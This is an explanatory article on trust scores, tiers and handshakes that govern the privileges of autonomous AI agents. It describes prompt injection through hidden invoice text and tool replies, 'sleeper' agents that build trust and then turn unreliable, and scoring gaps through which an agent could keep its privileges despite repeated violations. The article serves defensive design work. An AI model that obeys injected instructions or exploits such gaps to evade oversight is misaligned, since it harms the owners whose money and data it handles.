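# Trust scores for autonomous agents: losing privileges, getting them back, and who decides

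## What is an agent's trust score, and what does it control?

A trust score is a number that software computes from an AI agent's record and uses to decide what the agent may do. An agent here is a program that runs on an AI model, chooses actions and carries them out through tools (such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service) with limited human direction. A high score gives the agent access to more tools and leads other agents to accept more of its messages. When the score falls below a set threshold, the agent loses some of those privileges. In many designs this happens immediately, before any person has reviewed the case. Nearly all the designs date from 2025 and 2026, and most are toolkits, published patterns or preprints with little or no history of use.

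A wholesaler might use an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads mail sent to the accounts address, looks up the matching order in a database, and messages a second agent, which handles payments. The first agent can pay small bills itself. The wholesaler is the agent's *owner*, the party for whom it acts. The agent runs on a platform that belongs to another firm, the *operator*, whose software enforces the agent's permissions. The *scorer* computes the trust score, and may be the operator or a third party.

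### Identity, permission and record

Suppose the invoice agent asks the payments agent to send €4,800 to a supplier. Before the money moves, somebody has to establish who sent the request (authentication) and whether the sender may make requests of that kind (authorization). A digital signature can establish the sender's identity, and a rule in a policy file can specify what the sender may request. A trust score helps in judging how far the invoice agent's record justifies leaving that permission in place.

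Authentication and authorization don't need a trust score. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes deployments in which agents identify themselves with a fixed name and secret, and calls between agents don't identify the user who started the work. Red Hat proposes replacing the credential at every step with a short-lived one that covers only the next call and names both the user and the agent acting for that user. The payments agent could then verify that the invoice agent sent the request on the wholesaler's behalf and that the credential covered only that request, but it would still pay a forged invoice.

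Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework paper from Google DeepMind, separate trust from reputation. They define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that whoever hands over a task sets for that task. An agent with a good reputation can therefore still fall short when the stakes are high. By these definitions, most of what vendors call a trust score is a measure of reputation, and trust is the cut-off that somebody chose. For example, sample code in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, has one agent accept another only if the score produced by its history is at least 700 out of 1,000, a cut-off picked by a person.

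### Why permissions fixed at set-up fit badly

Conventional access control sets permissions when an administrator creates the account. That suits a payroll program, which behaves the same way from day to day. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design article from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, points out that an agent, by contrast, can be accurate one day and make things up the next because someone edited its prompt or its underlying model changed. According to AWS, most teams still choose between full access, which is risky, and read-only access, which leaves most of the agent's value unused.

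Agents also keep permissions after the reasons for them have gone. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, an article about Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, repeats the company's warning that agents gather access "that's rarely revoked". If the wholesaler lets its invoice agent send money during a busy quarter, the agent may well still have that permission two years later.

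An agent's behaviour can also change because of what it reads. A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. A thief can therefore email the wholesaler an invoice that includes, in white type on a white background, a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed and an instruction to pay the new account without mentioning it. A person wouldn't see this text, but the agent may act on it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads. In a developer post from April 2026, Microsoft points out that a tool's reply can also contain such instructions, and that they can spread through a whole chain of work because the output of one call becomes the input of the next.

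In an internal test for the same post, Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against agents whose only safeguard was written safety instructions. It found a policy violation rate of 26.67 percent, which it interprets as more than one attack in four succeeding. The sample is small, and Microsoft was making the case for its own product. Telemetry from real use provides rougher evidence. According to the Mondaq article, malicious links that arrived through model and tool outputs made up 52 percent of the attack activity Microsoft observed on AI workloads in its Azure cloud over 90 days. That figure is a share of attacks, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary invoice agent encounters one.

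The forged invoice gets past both of the older checks because the agent is who it claims to be and is allowed to send money. Tomašev and colleagues connect this to the "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid credentials.

There is a good argument against fixed permissions, but it also counts against trust scores. If a model update can make a careful agent careless overnight, the agent's record from before the update is weak evidence of how it will behave afterward, and so is a score based on that record. A record of past invoices also can't show that the next one contains a planted instruction. If the score is the only safeguard, the agent will make the first bad payment with all the privileges it had the day before.

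AWS covers part of this gap in other ways. Its design checks each tool call before it runs. It also tests every change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, and blocks the new version if it makes even one unauthorized tool call in an adversarial test case. The article gives no rule for whether a version that passes inherits the old version's score.

### Once round the loop

The designs differ in detail, but nearly all of them use a loop in which evidence feeds a score, the score sets a tier, the tier sets privileges, and the agent's use of those privileges produces new evidence. The AWS design is explicit enough that we can trace this loop for the invoice agent.

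Each tool call leaves a record, which the scoring software rates on signals such as whether a person overrode the agent or the agent had to retry. An event that counts against the agent is called an *anomaly*, but it isn't necessarily a fault. For example, Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a security product that flags risky agents, treats a sudden rise in sign-ins and visits to unfamiliar resources as warning signs. An invoice agent that is working perfectly may well show both at the end of a quarter.

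The software then combines the agent's recent record into one score. AWS's score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the last 50 actions, but formulas vary widely between designs. The score places the agent in a *tier*, a named band of scores. AWS's tiers are Probation, Supervised, Trusted and Autonomous. If the invoice agent falls from Trusted to Supervised, that is a *demotion*, a move to a lower tier that takes away some privileges. The agent can still prepare a payment, but a person must now approve any high-risk operation.

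A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the change. It checks every call against the current rules, so enforcement does not depend on the agent's cooperation. At the lowest tier, the gateway also removes forbidden tools from the list the agent sees, on the theory that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen.

The agent's new privileges then affect what evidence is available for its next score. At Supervised, people approve or reject the payments the agent proposes, and their rejections count in the score. If they reject 30 percent, the agent's safety rating cannot exceed 70. At Probation, the agent may only read and list. Even a spotless record of reading provides no evidence about how it handles payments, yet someone will later have to decide whether to let it make them again. In Microsoft's toolkit, according to mosiddi, an agent's score also gradually falls if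 the agent sends no positive signals.

A single score also mixes largely unrelated skills. An agent may read invoices very well and judge bank details badly. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents across a firm, therefore assigns trust separately to each skill. There are four levels: the agent drafts but never acts, acts after a person approves each draft, acts while a person checks a sample, or acts freely under later audit. The invoice agent could then match an invoice to its order freely, subject to later audit, but only draft the payment. The design doesn't specify how outcomes should move a skill between levels, which a score is supposed to determine. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest, as one option, replacing the single number with a portfolio of signed credentials for particular skills.

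### Where the parts come from

The idea of nested permission levels comes from processor design. The Multics operating system, begun in the 1960s, arranged programs in concentric rings, with the most powerful code at the centre. Intel later built four rings into its processors, numbered 0 to 3, but most operating systems use only ring 0, for the kernel, which controls the machine, and ring 3, for ordinary programs. Microsoft's toolkit copies the numbering, so a lower *privilege ring* means more power. Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), a design record from March, explains that fixed roles do not capture how risky an action is at the moment it runs, whether anyone can reverse it, or how trust decays.

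The analogy with processor rings fits containment but not promotion. In the toolkit, new agents start in ring 3 and, as mosiddi puts it, "earn their way up". An agent in ring 0 can modify policies. An ordinary program never moves into the kernel by behaving well, so half a century of experience with processor rings doesn't support promoting agents for good behavior.

The step owes more to reputation systems. From the 1990s, eBay buyers and sellers who had never met rated each other after a sale, and later traders consulted the ratings. Researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of programs that cooperate or compete) faced a similar problem when one program had to hand work to another that it did not control. In the Contract Net Protocol, which dates from 1980, an agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks the most suitable. Tomašev and colleagues say this research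 explored trust mechanisms but find that multi-agent systems lack ways to enforce accountability. A poor trust score can also shut an agent out of its tools before anyone makes a decision, whereas a poor eBay rating mostly left the decision to the next buyer.

Trust scores also draw on zero-trust security, in which the system verifies every request afresh, even one from inside the network or from a caller that passed an earlier check. The standard reference, a 2020 publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, allows a system to compute a score from several sources of information, sometimes including the requester's recent history, and to grant access above a threshold. Agent trust scores are a version of this that gives the history much more weight, but a design that let a high score replace the check on each call would no longer be zero trust.

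### Who proposes such scores, and who uses them

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 as open-source software under the MIT licence. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes scores from 0 to 1,000 with five behavioural tiers, along with execution rings and a kill switch. The toolkit is a public preview, so its features may change, and mosiddi warns that operators must review and adapt the sample policies before production use. Microsoft cites more than 9,500 tests, but these check whether the software works as written, not whether the scores pick out the right agents.

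The AWS pattern names Amazon products for each part and offers its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template for one agent, but it reports no deployment or results. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, February 2026) is more abstract. It proposes a framework of "graduated authority", in which agents with low trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with little intervention. An agent would keep its permissions only as long as it kept up the required trust measures, and a sudden fall in its reputation would cancel its active credentials throughout the delegation chain. The paper reports no trial of the framework.

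*AgentCap* (2026), a preprint, withdraws an agent's *capabilities*, permissions for one kind of action on one resource, in steps as its trust score falls, and tests this rule in 23 configurations. Another preprint, *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026), has agents gain authority slowly and lose it at once. Individuals have also submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, but none of these drafts is a standard. Anyone may submit a draft, which carries no IETF endorsement and lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

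There is little evidence that companies use trust scores in practice. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies use agents, but that figure does not measure how many score them. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a short technology assessment, recommends a limited trial of Microsoft's toolkit and notes that it had "no cited production deployments to reason from". One reviewer's failure to find deployments is weak evidence that there are none, but the vendors' own posts do not name any either.

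The closest thing to a trust score in a shipped product is the risk level in Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it. According to Microsoft's documentation, policies can block an agent at high risk, and an administrator can mark the agent as safe, which resets the level to none. All the detections run offline, so the flag can come well after the event. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the access policy for agents either allows or blocks the issue of a credential, which makes it less fine-grained than a set of tiers. On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced something closer to a graded scheme. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, the new features limit what an agent can reach based on its task, its current risk and company policy, and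 can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee it works for.

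## How is the score calculated?

A trust score reduces a log of events to a single number. Microsoft's toolkit keeps a running average for each of five aspects of an agent's behaviour and adds the averages. Other designs count successes and failures, or collect reports from agents that have worked with the one being scored. With any method, the scorer has to decide how to treat an agent that does most things well and one thing dangerously.

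### A weighted sum of moving averages

In Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for programmers, events feed five dimensions, each with its own weight:

| Dimension | Weight | What feeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | Results of policy checks |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | Whether the agent keeps to its computing budget |
| Output quality | 0.20 | Whether the recipient accepts the agent's work |
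| Security posture | 0.25 | Whether the agent stays inside its permitted boundaries |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | Whether its handshakes with other agents succeed |

An event produces a signal, *v*, between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Each dimension has a score from 0 to 100, and when a signal arrives the software updates that score:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × 100*v*

This is an exponential moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.1. The software then multiplies each dimension's score by its weight, adds up the results and multiplies the sum by ten, which gives a total between 0 and 1,000. New agents start with 50 in every dimension, for a total of 500. If the payments agent accepts an invoice that a new invoice agent has matched, the invoice agent's output quality rises from 50 to 55, which adds 10 points to its total.

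The average favors recent signals. Each new signal reduces the influence of every earlier one in the same dimension by a tenth, so a signal loses about half its influence after seven more and nearly all of it after 44. If the invoice agent handles a hundred invoices a day, its output quality score mostly reflects the last half day of work, and a year without errors before that has almost no effect.

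When an agent succeeds at a task, the software records a positive signal for both policy compliance and output quality, but a failure counts only against output quality. Microsoft chose this design because an agent can fail at a task and still follow the rules. That is reasonable, but an agent can also complete a task while breaking the rules. If the invoice agent pays a forged invoice and nobody notices, the software may well record a success and raise the agent's policy compliance score.

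The published weights imply that one success raises a new agent's score from 500 to 522.5, while one failure lowers it to 490. If the scorer receives only task results, the score of an agent that fails half its tasks settles at around 625, well above where it started.

### Counts of successes and failures

A scorer can also treat each check on the agent as a pass or a fail and estimate how likely the agent is to pass the next one. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. The number of passes, *a*, and the number of fails, *b*, set its shape, and its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the score. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on groups of cooperating agents, uses this method and cites Jøsang and Ismail's "beta reputation system" of 2002 as an earlier example.

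Nipu and colleagues give recent outcomes more weight than old ones, and failures more weight than successes. Before each update, they multiply the two counts by a forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1. A success then adds 1 to *a*, and a failure adds a larger number, *w*, to *b*.

Suppose an agent passes each check with probability *p*. We can work out where its score comes to rest:

1. On average, a check adds *p* to the success count and *w*(1 − *p*) to the failure count.
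2. Forgetting removes a fraction 1 − γ of each count.
3. A count stops changing, on average, when the gain equals the loss. That happens at *a* = *p*/(1 − γ) and *b* = *w*(1 − *p*)/(1 − γ).
4. In *a*/(*a* + *b*) the factor 1 − γ cancels, which leaves

resting score = *p* / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*))

With *w* = 3, the resting value for an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. For an agent that passes 30 percent, it is about 0.13. The forgetting factor changes how fast the score approaches its resting value, but not the value itself.

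With any *w* above 1, the score understates the agent's reliability, except at 0 and 100 percent. Nipu and colleagues want this because it makes trust fall faster than it rises. An agent that scores 0.75 is therefore right more than three times out of four. An operator who sets the cut-off at 0.9, intending to require 90 percent reliability, actually requires 96.4 percent.

In the preprint's trial runs, γ is 0.985, so a result loses half its influence after about 46 further checks, compared with seven signals in Microsoft's average. Unlike a moving average, the sum of the two counts also shows how long an agent's record is, up to the limit that forgetting imposes. Nine passes out of ten and 900 out of 1,000 give the same ratio, but the second agent has a much longer record. Nipu and colleagues don't use this information because they grant permissions on the mean alone.

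### Reports from other agents

Both methods so far assume that the scorer can observe the agent. In an open network, where agents belong to many firms, the other agents that have dealt with an agent may have most of the evidence about it.

The classic method for combining such reports is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some computers passed off junk files as music. Each computer rates each of the others as the number of good downloads it received from that computer minus the number of bad ones, counting negative results as zero. It then divides these ratings by their total so that they add up to one. A computer's score is the sum of the ratings the others give it, each multiplied by the rater's own score. Because every score depends on the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the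 scores barely change.

In an invented example with three agents, a payments agent gives 0.8 of its trust to an invoice agent and 0.2 to a stock agent. The invoice and stock agents each split their trust evenly between the other two agents. If all three start with a score of one third, the invoice agent's score rises to 0.43 after the first round. After several more rounds, the scores settle at 0.40 for the invoice agent, 0.33 for the payments agent and 0.27 for the stock agent.

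EigenTrust scores always add up to 1, so they only rank agents against one another. If a hundred more agents join, the invoice agent's score will probably shrink even if its conduct hasn't changed, and a fixed cut-off like Microsoft's 700 would make no sense without some conversion. EigenTrust also has no way to express distrust. Because it turns negative balances into zeros, an agent rates a partner that has cheated it the same as one it has never met. This is a much bigger problem when deciding which agent to demote than when choosing where to download a song.

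The algorithm also gives a fixed share of trust to a few computers that the network's designers trusted from the start. This limits what a group of computers can gain by rating one another highly, though false reports remain the method's main weakness. Whoever picks the trusted computers also has considerable power over the scores.

Recent proposals tend to use other agents' reports as one of several inputs. *AGTP-TRUST* (Hood, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, lists peer reputation as one of five score dimensions, alongside provenance, attestation, behavioural history and compliance. Microsoft is more cautious in its draft specification, *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025). The specification lets one agent endorse another, but the endorsements are not yet cryptographically signed, and Microsoft advises treating them as information, not proof.

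Reports may use different units. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* scores agents from the feedback that others post under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identity and reputation. The standard accepts almost any number as feedback, so one entry may be a mark out of 100 and the next a response time in milliseconds or a sum in dollars. If a scorer capped every value at 100, a slow response of 450 milliseconds would get full marks. Quicknode therefore averages only feedback with labels from an approved list.

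### Can strength in one dimension hide failure in another?

In a weighted sum, high marks in one dimension can make up for low marks in others. The figures that follow are calculations from Microsoft's published formula, not measurements of running software.

Take an invoice agent with a perfect record and a total of 1,000. It commits a security violation, for example by trying to send supplier data to an outside address. Its security score drops from 100 to 90, and since security has a quarter of the weight, the total drops to 975. After *n* violations in a row the total is

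1000 − 250 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

which comes to 914 after the fourth violation and 898 after the fifth. Only the fifth takes the agent below 900 and out of the top tier, "verified partner". However many follow, the total can't fall below 750 through the security dimension alone, so the agent remains in the "trusted" tier, which begins at 700.

Unbroken runs of violations are unlikely, and occasional violations lower the score even less. If an agent has perfect marks elsewhere but oversteps its boundaries once in every ten security events, its score would move between about 962 and 985, and it would remain a verified partner. Microsoft's tutorial includes a sample rule that runs before all others and allows verified partners to act unconditionally.

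Security violations alone can push an agent from the default score of 500 toward 375 but no lower, so it stays above 300, the line below which the software revokes an agent. How soon it loses its tier depends on which document the operator follows. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May with the same five weights, starts the "standard" tier at 500, so the agent drops out of that tier after one violation, which lowers its score to 487.5. The tutorial starts the tier at 400, so the agent would keep it until the sixteenth violation.

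The revocation threshold is hard to reach even when an agent fails on several dimensions at once, because the software revokes only agents that score below 300. Suppose an agent breaks every policy, has all its work rejected and violates its boundaries at every opportunity, but keeps to its computing budget and completes every handshake. The last two dimensions together contribute 300 points, so the agent's total falls toward 300 but never below it.

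#### What the code does

Microsoft's published code for Rust programs, Agent Governance Toolkit's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, does not match the published formula. It updates each dimension as described, with the same smoothing factor, but then takes an unweighted average of the dimensions that have received signals so far. It also revokes below 200, not 300. Microsoft's May draft requires every language version to conform to it, but the different weighting may be permissible because the earlier draft marks the five weights as defaults.

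With a plain average, an agent's score can fall when a new dimension is first measured, even if the agent behaved correctly. Suppose an agent has reached 100 in policy compliance and output quality and has no signals in the other dimensions, so its total is 1,000. Its first security event adds a third dimension, which starts at 50. If the event is a violation, the total drops to 817, a much sharper fall than the published formula gives. If the agent acted correctly, the total still drops to 850, which takes it out of the top tier.

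Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives another formula, with four parts instead of five: compliance (0.35), task success (0.25), behaviour (0.25) and identity (0.15). Its penalties are fixed. Each anomaly takes 200 points off the behaviour part, which runs from 0 to 1,000, and each policy violation takes 50 off compliance. Agents start at 600 with a verified human sponsor, 450 without one and 200 if the operator discovers them running unregistered. The table applies all three versions to an agent with full marks in every part, counting a security fault as an anomaly under the calibration guide's formula.

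| | Tutorial and May draft | Calibration guide | Rust code, 3.7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Five weighted parts | Four weighted parts | Plain average |
| Total after one security fault | 975 | 950 | 980 |
| Fault that takes it below 900 | Fifth | Third | Seventh |
| Lowest total through this part alone | 750 | 750 | 800 |
| Line for revocation or suspension | Below 300 | Below 300 | Below 200 |

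In all three, an agent with full marks elsewhere can fail at security indefinitely and keep a total of 750 or more.

#### Other controls that might intervene

Besides the score, the toolkit has a monitor that quarantines an agent after 10 attempts to use capabilities it doesn't have, after 20 failures in a row, or after more than 100 tool calls in a minute. An agent that repeatedly tries to use forbidden resources could therefore be quarantined while its score is still excellent. Microsoft deliberately keeps the monitor separate from the scoring software, so a quarantine lowers the score only if the operator writes code to connect them.

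The May draft adds a direct deduction for a "trust event". The software subtracts 100 times the event's severity, so an agent loses 80 points at once for a violation rated 0.8, and agents that have worked with it lose some points too. In the Agent Governance Toolkit's Rust code, however, the component that makes this deduction keeps its own set of scores and doesn't pass the result to the five-dimension total. An operator who checks only that total could therefore miss the deduction.

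The draft also specifies an alarm for shifts in an agent's habits. The software compares the mix of actions in the last hour with the mix over the previous 30 days, using a standard measure called KL divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ. The default alarm level is 0.5. If payments made up 10 percent of the invoice agent's actions and rise to 40 percent, the measure is about 0.31 and the alarm stays off. At 60 percent, it is about 0.75 and the alarm goes off. Because the measure is based on how often the agent takes each kind of action, a single payment to a thief would probably not set off the alarm.

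Finally, Microsoft allows a ceiling on the score of an agent that works for another agent. With a ceiling of 600, an agent whose calculated score is 800 gets 600. A ceiling keeps an agent with a high average from gaining privileges that someone decided it shouldn't have, but it applies to good and bad agents alike.

### Floors and weakest links

AWS also uses a weighted sum. Accuracy counts for 25 percent; safety, consistency and compliance for 20 percent each; and efficiency for 15 percent. On its own, this sum has the same defect as Microsoft's. An agent with a safety score of zero and full marks elsewhere would get 80 out of 100, well within the Trusted tier. AWS therefore sets a minimum safety score, and an agent that drops below it moves down a tier immediately, whatever its total.

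A floor is simple to explain to an owner, and it prevents good accuracy from offsetting bad safety. Its effect depends on where it is set, and AWS gives no number. If people reject 30 percent of an agent's proposals, AWS caps its safety score at 70. With full marks elsewhere, the agent's total is still 94, which puts it in the Autonomous tier, where people only review actions afterwards. A floor at 75 would catch this agent, but a floor at 65 would not. Without a floor, people would have to reject more than 45 percent of its proposals before it dropped out of that tier.

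A floor protects only the dimension it is set on. Nipu and colleagues change how the dimensions combine. Trust-Gated Capability Control (TGCC), their system, keeps a separate Beta score for each of five layers: epistemic (whether the agent's claims are right and its confidence justified), behavioural, role, social and institutional. They are concerned about a "sleeper", an agent that gains trust by behaving agreeably and continues to do so after its claims have become unreliable.

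The calculation begins with prerequisites. A layer counts for less if a layer it depends on is weak. With a single prerequisite, the formula is

effective score = own score × (1 − *c* × (1 − prerequisite's score))

where *c* runs from 0, for no dependence, to 1, for full dependence. If there are several prerequisites, the software multiplies in one such factor for each. With full dependence, a behavioural score of 0.75 on top of an epistemic score of 0.13 shrinks to about 0.09.

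TGCC then combines the five effective scores in a way that gives low scores more influence. It raises each score to a negative power *r*, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*r*. Raising a small number to a negative power makes it very large, so the weakest layer dominates the average. As *r* goes toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest effective score, as in a pure weakest-link rule. The weights also shift toward layers that have recently caused harm.

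An agent receives a capability only if its combined score meets the threshold for that capability and its score on each layer the capability specifically requires meets a separate threshold. The software repeats this test at every step and withdraws the capability as soon as the agent fails.

When one layer fails, TGCC's combined score can fall much further than an ordinary average. With *w* = 3, an agent that is 90 percent reliable in every layer settles at a score of 0.75 in each. If its epistemic reliability then falls to 30 percent, an equally weighted average drops from 0.75 to 0.63, a change too small to cross many thresholds. With *r* = −6 and every other layer fully dependent on the epistemic one, TGCC's combined score drops from 0.58 to 0.10.

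With the same figures, an agent that is equally reliable in every layer scores 0.58, where an average would give it 0.75, because the formula counts the epistemic layer's shortfall again in each layer that depends on it. For comparison, the threshold for withdrawing a high-risk capability in the preprint's simulation is 0.55. An operator who adopts the formula but keeps thresholds meant for an average will withdraw capabilities from reliable agents.

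Nipu and colleagues prove that their rule stops a sleeper from using good behaviour to keep dangerous permissions. The proof assumes that every layer has a check that detects failure, even if the check is noisy, and that the designer knows which layers depend on which. The first assumption is the main problem for the wholesaler, because the formula only stops an average from hiding faults that have been detected. If nothing in the system can tell a forged change of bank details from a real one, the invoice agent's epistemic score stays high and TGCC grants the payment.

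### Skill at one task says little about another

Even if the dimensions are combined soundly, a score can mislead when the agent's record comes from a different kind of work from the task at hand. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps trust separate for each skill for this reason. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reliability of an agent built on a language model can vary greatly with the prompt, the tools and the task, while most existing reputation systems were designed for people or connected devices.

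*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. A card records how often the agent succeeded, how recently, and how strictly someone checked the result. Stricter checks count for more because passing an automated test is weaker evidence than satisfying an expert who was trying to find fault.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented marketplace where a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92 percent success, according to automated tests, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks with 88 percent success and 30 security audits with 85 percent success, and experts reviewed the audits by hand. A single score would probably favour the first agent, but AgentReputation picks the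 second because it ignores the debugging tasks. The researchers have not tested the concept, so they don't yet know whether the rule would choose better auditors.

Each separate card also holds less evidence. With an 85 percent success rate over 30 audits, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68 to 94 percent, whereas 500 debugging tasks are enough to estimate the first agent's rate to within two or three points. If the scorer divides the work more finely, say into audits of payment software and audits of everything else, each card becomes more relevant but its figure becomes less certain. A new agent has no card for most of what it might do. Chishti and colleagues leave open how it should get its first one, but suggest that it might post a larger deposit, start on tasks in a sealed test environment, or do demonstration work.

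## How does one agent check another's score before accepting a message?

When the invoice agent asks the payments agent to send €4,800, the payments agent needs a score that the invoice agent can't have made up. Microsoft's draft specification covers this in AgentMesh, the part of its toolkit that handles dealings between agents. The payments agent establishes who is asking, then looks up the score in a *registry*, a record outside the agents that holds their identities and authoritative scores. Microsoft calls this exchange a handshake.

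### The handshake

Every agent has an identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs with the private key, which it never shares. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, and the registry holds a copy of that. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The payments agent generates a challenge, which includes a random 32-byte number and expires after 30 seconds.
2. It looks up the invoice agent in the registry, and stops if the registry doesn't list that agent as active.
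3. The invoice agent joins the challenge's ID and random number to a random number of its own and its identifier, signs the result and sends it back.
4. The payments agent runs eight checks in a fixed order and rejects the invoice agent at the first failure.

| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| The response has the ID of this challenge | An answer to some other challenge |
| The challenge has not expired | A late answer |
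| The identifier is the expected one | Another registered agent answering instead |
| The registry lists the agent as active | An unknown or deactivated agent |
| The signature fits the public key in the registry | An impostor, or a replayed response |
| The public key in the response matches the registry's | A substituted key |
| The score in the registry meets the threshold | An agent with a poor record, or an inflated score |
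| The registry lists the required capabilities | An agent claiming permissions it doesn't have |

The signature check is the main defense against impersonation. A thief who knows the invoice agent's identifier but lacks its private key can't produce a valid signature, and can't reuse one recorded from yesterday's handshake because it covers yesterday's random number. But a thief who steals the key or takes over the agent passes both tests.

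The specification derives an agent's identifier from its public key, whereas Microsoft's *Tutorial 02 — Trust and Identity* derives it from the agent's name and organisation. The registry's copy of the key matters more in the tutorial's version, because anyone who knows the name and organisation could work out the identifier, and only the registered key would then distinguish the real agent from an impostor.

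Microsoft describes the handshake as mutual, but one run verifies only the agent that answers. To verify the payments agent as well, the invoice agent has to issue its own challenge. The signature covers the challenge but not the payment request that follows. To protect the connection, Microsoft recommends combining the handshake with mutual TLS, a form of encryption in which both ends present certificates.

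### Scores that agents report about themselves

The invoice agent's response has a field for its own trust score, but Microsoft forbids using this number in access decisions. In the sample code in Microsoft's identity tutorial, the responding agent fills in the field itself, with 800. Anyone who took over the agent could set the number, so it would be least reliable when the payments agent most needs a correct one. The signature in the specification's worked example doesn't cover the field, and if it did, it would prove only that the agent had claimed that score.

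In AgentMesh, an agent's signature on its card is little evidence that the trust score on the card is accurate. An agent publishes the card to advertise its name and capabilities, and signs it with its own key. The card includes a trust score between 0 and 1, which defaults to 1, so a new agent that nobody has scored can show a perfect score under a valid signature. This does no harm as long as the receiving software ignores the card's score and uses the registry's.

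Some parts of the toolkit leave this check to the programmer. Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* explains how to control access to tools over MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. The guide's proxy decides whether a tool call may go ahead, but it receives the agent's score from the program that calls it. The sample policy requires a score of 800 to write a file, so if the program took the score from the agent's own message, any agent could write files by claiming 800.

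### How a newcomer gets past the threshold

In the specification's example, an agent with the default score of 500 attempts a handshake that requires 700. It passes every identity check but fails on the score, and the handshake returns "Trust score 500 below required 700". The default threshold is also 700 in the *trust bridge*, the component that keeps an agent's list of verified peers. With default settings, the payments agent would therefore reject every new invoice agent, and the invoice agent couldn't earn the missing 200 points by dealing with it.

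Newcomers can build up their scores if some receivers accept lower ones. The guide's trust server, which keeps scores and answers queries about them, has a default minimum of 500, which is also a newcomer's starting score. It adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 20 for a failure, so a newcomer needs 20 straight successes to reach 700. If it fails one task in ten, it gains 7 points per task on average and needs about 29 tasks. If it fails one in three, its gains and losses cancel out on average. A failure on the first task leaves it at 480, below the server's minimum.

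The five-part weighted formula gives almost the same answer for a perfect start, 21 successes in a row. But task results count toward only two of the five parts, so they can't raise the total above 725 however many tasks the agent completes. An agent that fails more than one task in eight will settle below 700 unless it also has good marks for security, resource use or handshakes.

Refusing a new agent for its low score can lower that score further. If the operator's software records the refusal as a failed handshake, the weighted formula takes off 7.5 points, and the new agent drops from 500 to 492.5, which puts it below the "standard" tier. An operator can avoid this by recording refusals for a low score separately from handshakes that fail because of a bad signature.

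The wholesaler could let a new invoice agent match invoices to orders for a receiver that accepts scores of 500 or higher, and keep the threshold of 700 for payments. This limits the damage a new agent can do, but the record it builds is mostly about matching, not payments.

#### Endorsements

A new agent might instead rely on an endorsement. Microsoft lets a receiver lower its threshold for an agent with a strong endorsement from a trusted authority, although the agent must still complete the handshake. In one example endorsement from the specification, a compliance authority states that an agent poses limited risk under the EU AI Act.

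Because endorsements are still unsigned, anyone who can write to the endorsement registry could enter the same text in the authority's name. If the payments agent then lowered its threshold from 700 to 500, the newcomer would pass all eight checks without forging any part of the handshake. Microsoft otherwise advises treating endorsements as information, which is hard to reconcile with letting them change a threshold. Its companion specification on identity is stricter and lists "no unsigned assertions are trusted" among its design principles. A receiver that follows this principle shouldn't lower its threshold for an endorsement until endorsements are signed.

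### How long an old score survives

AgentMesh saves the result of a successful handshake for 900 seconds by default. If the payments agent starts another handshake with the same agent during that time, the software returns the saved result without checking the registry.

Suppose the invoice agent passes at 10:00 with a score of 800, and the scorer cuts its score to 400 at 10:01. The payments agent may keep receiving the old score of 800 until 10:15. AgentMesh's behaviour monitor allows up to 100 tool calls a minute, so the invoice agent could make 1,400 calls in those 14 minutes without triggering a quarantine.

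The trust bridge's own records can last even longer. When an agent calls a tool over MCP, the bridge compares the caller's stored score with the threshold. The record includes the time of the last verification, but this check doesn't use it, so a score from last week would still count unless something had triggered a new handshake. Microsoft recommends lowering an agent's effective score if the agent hasn't been re-verified for some time, but leaves the rate and the time limit to whoever writes the software.

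#### Does revocation clear the saved result?

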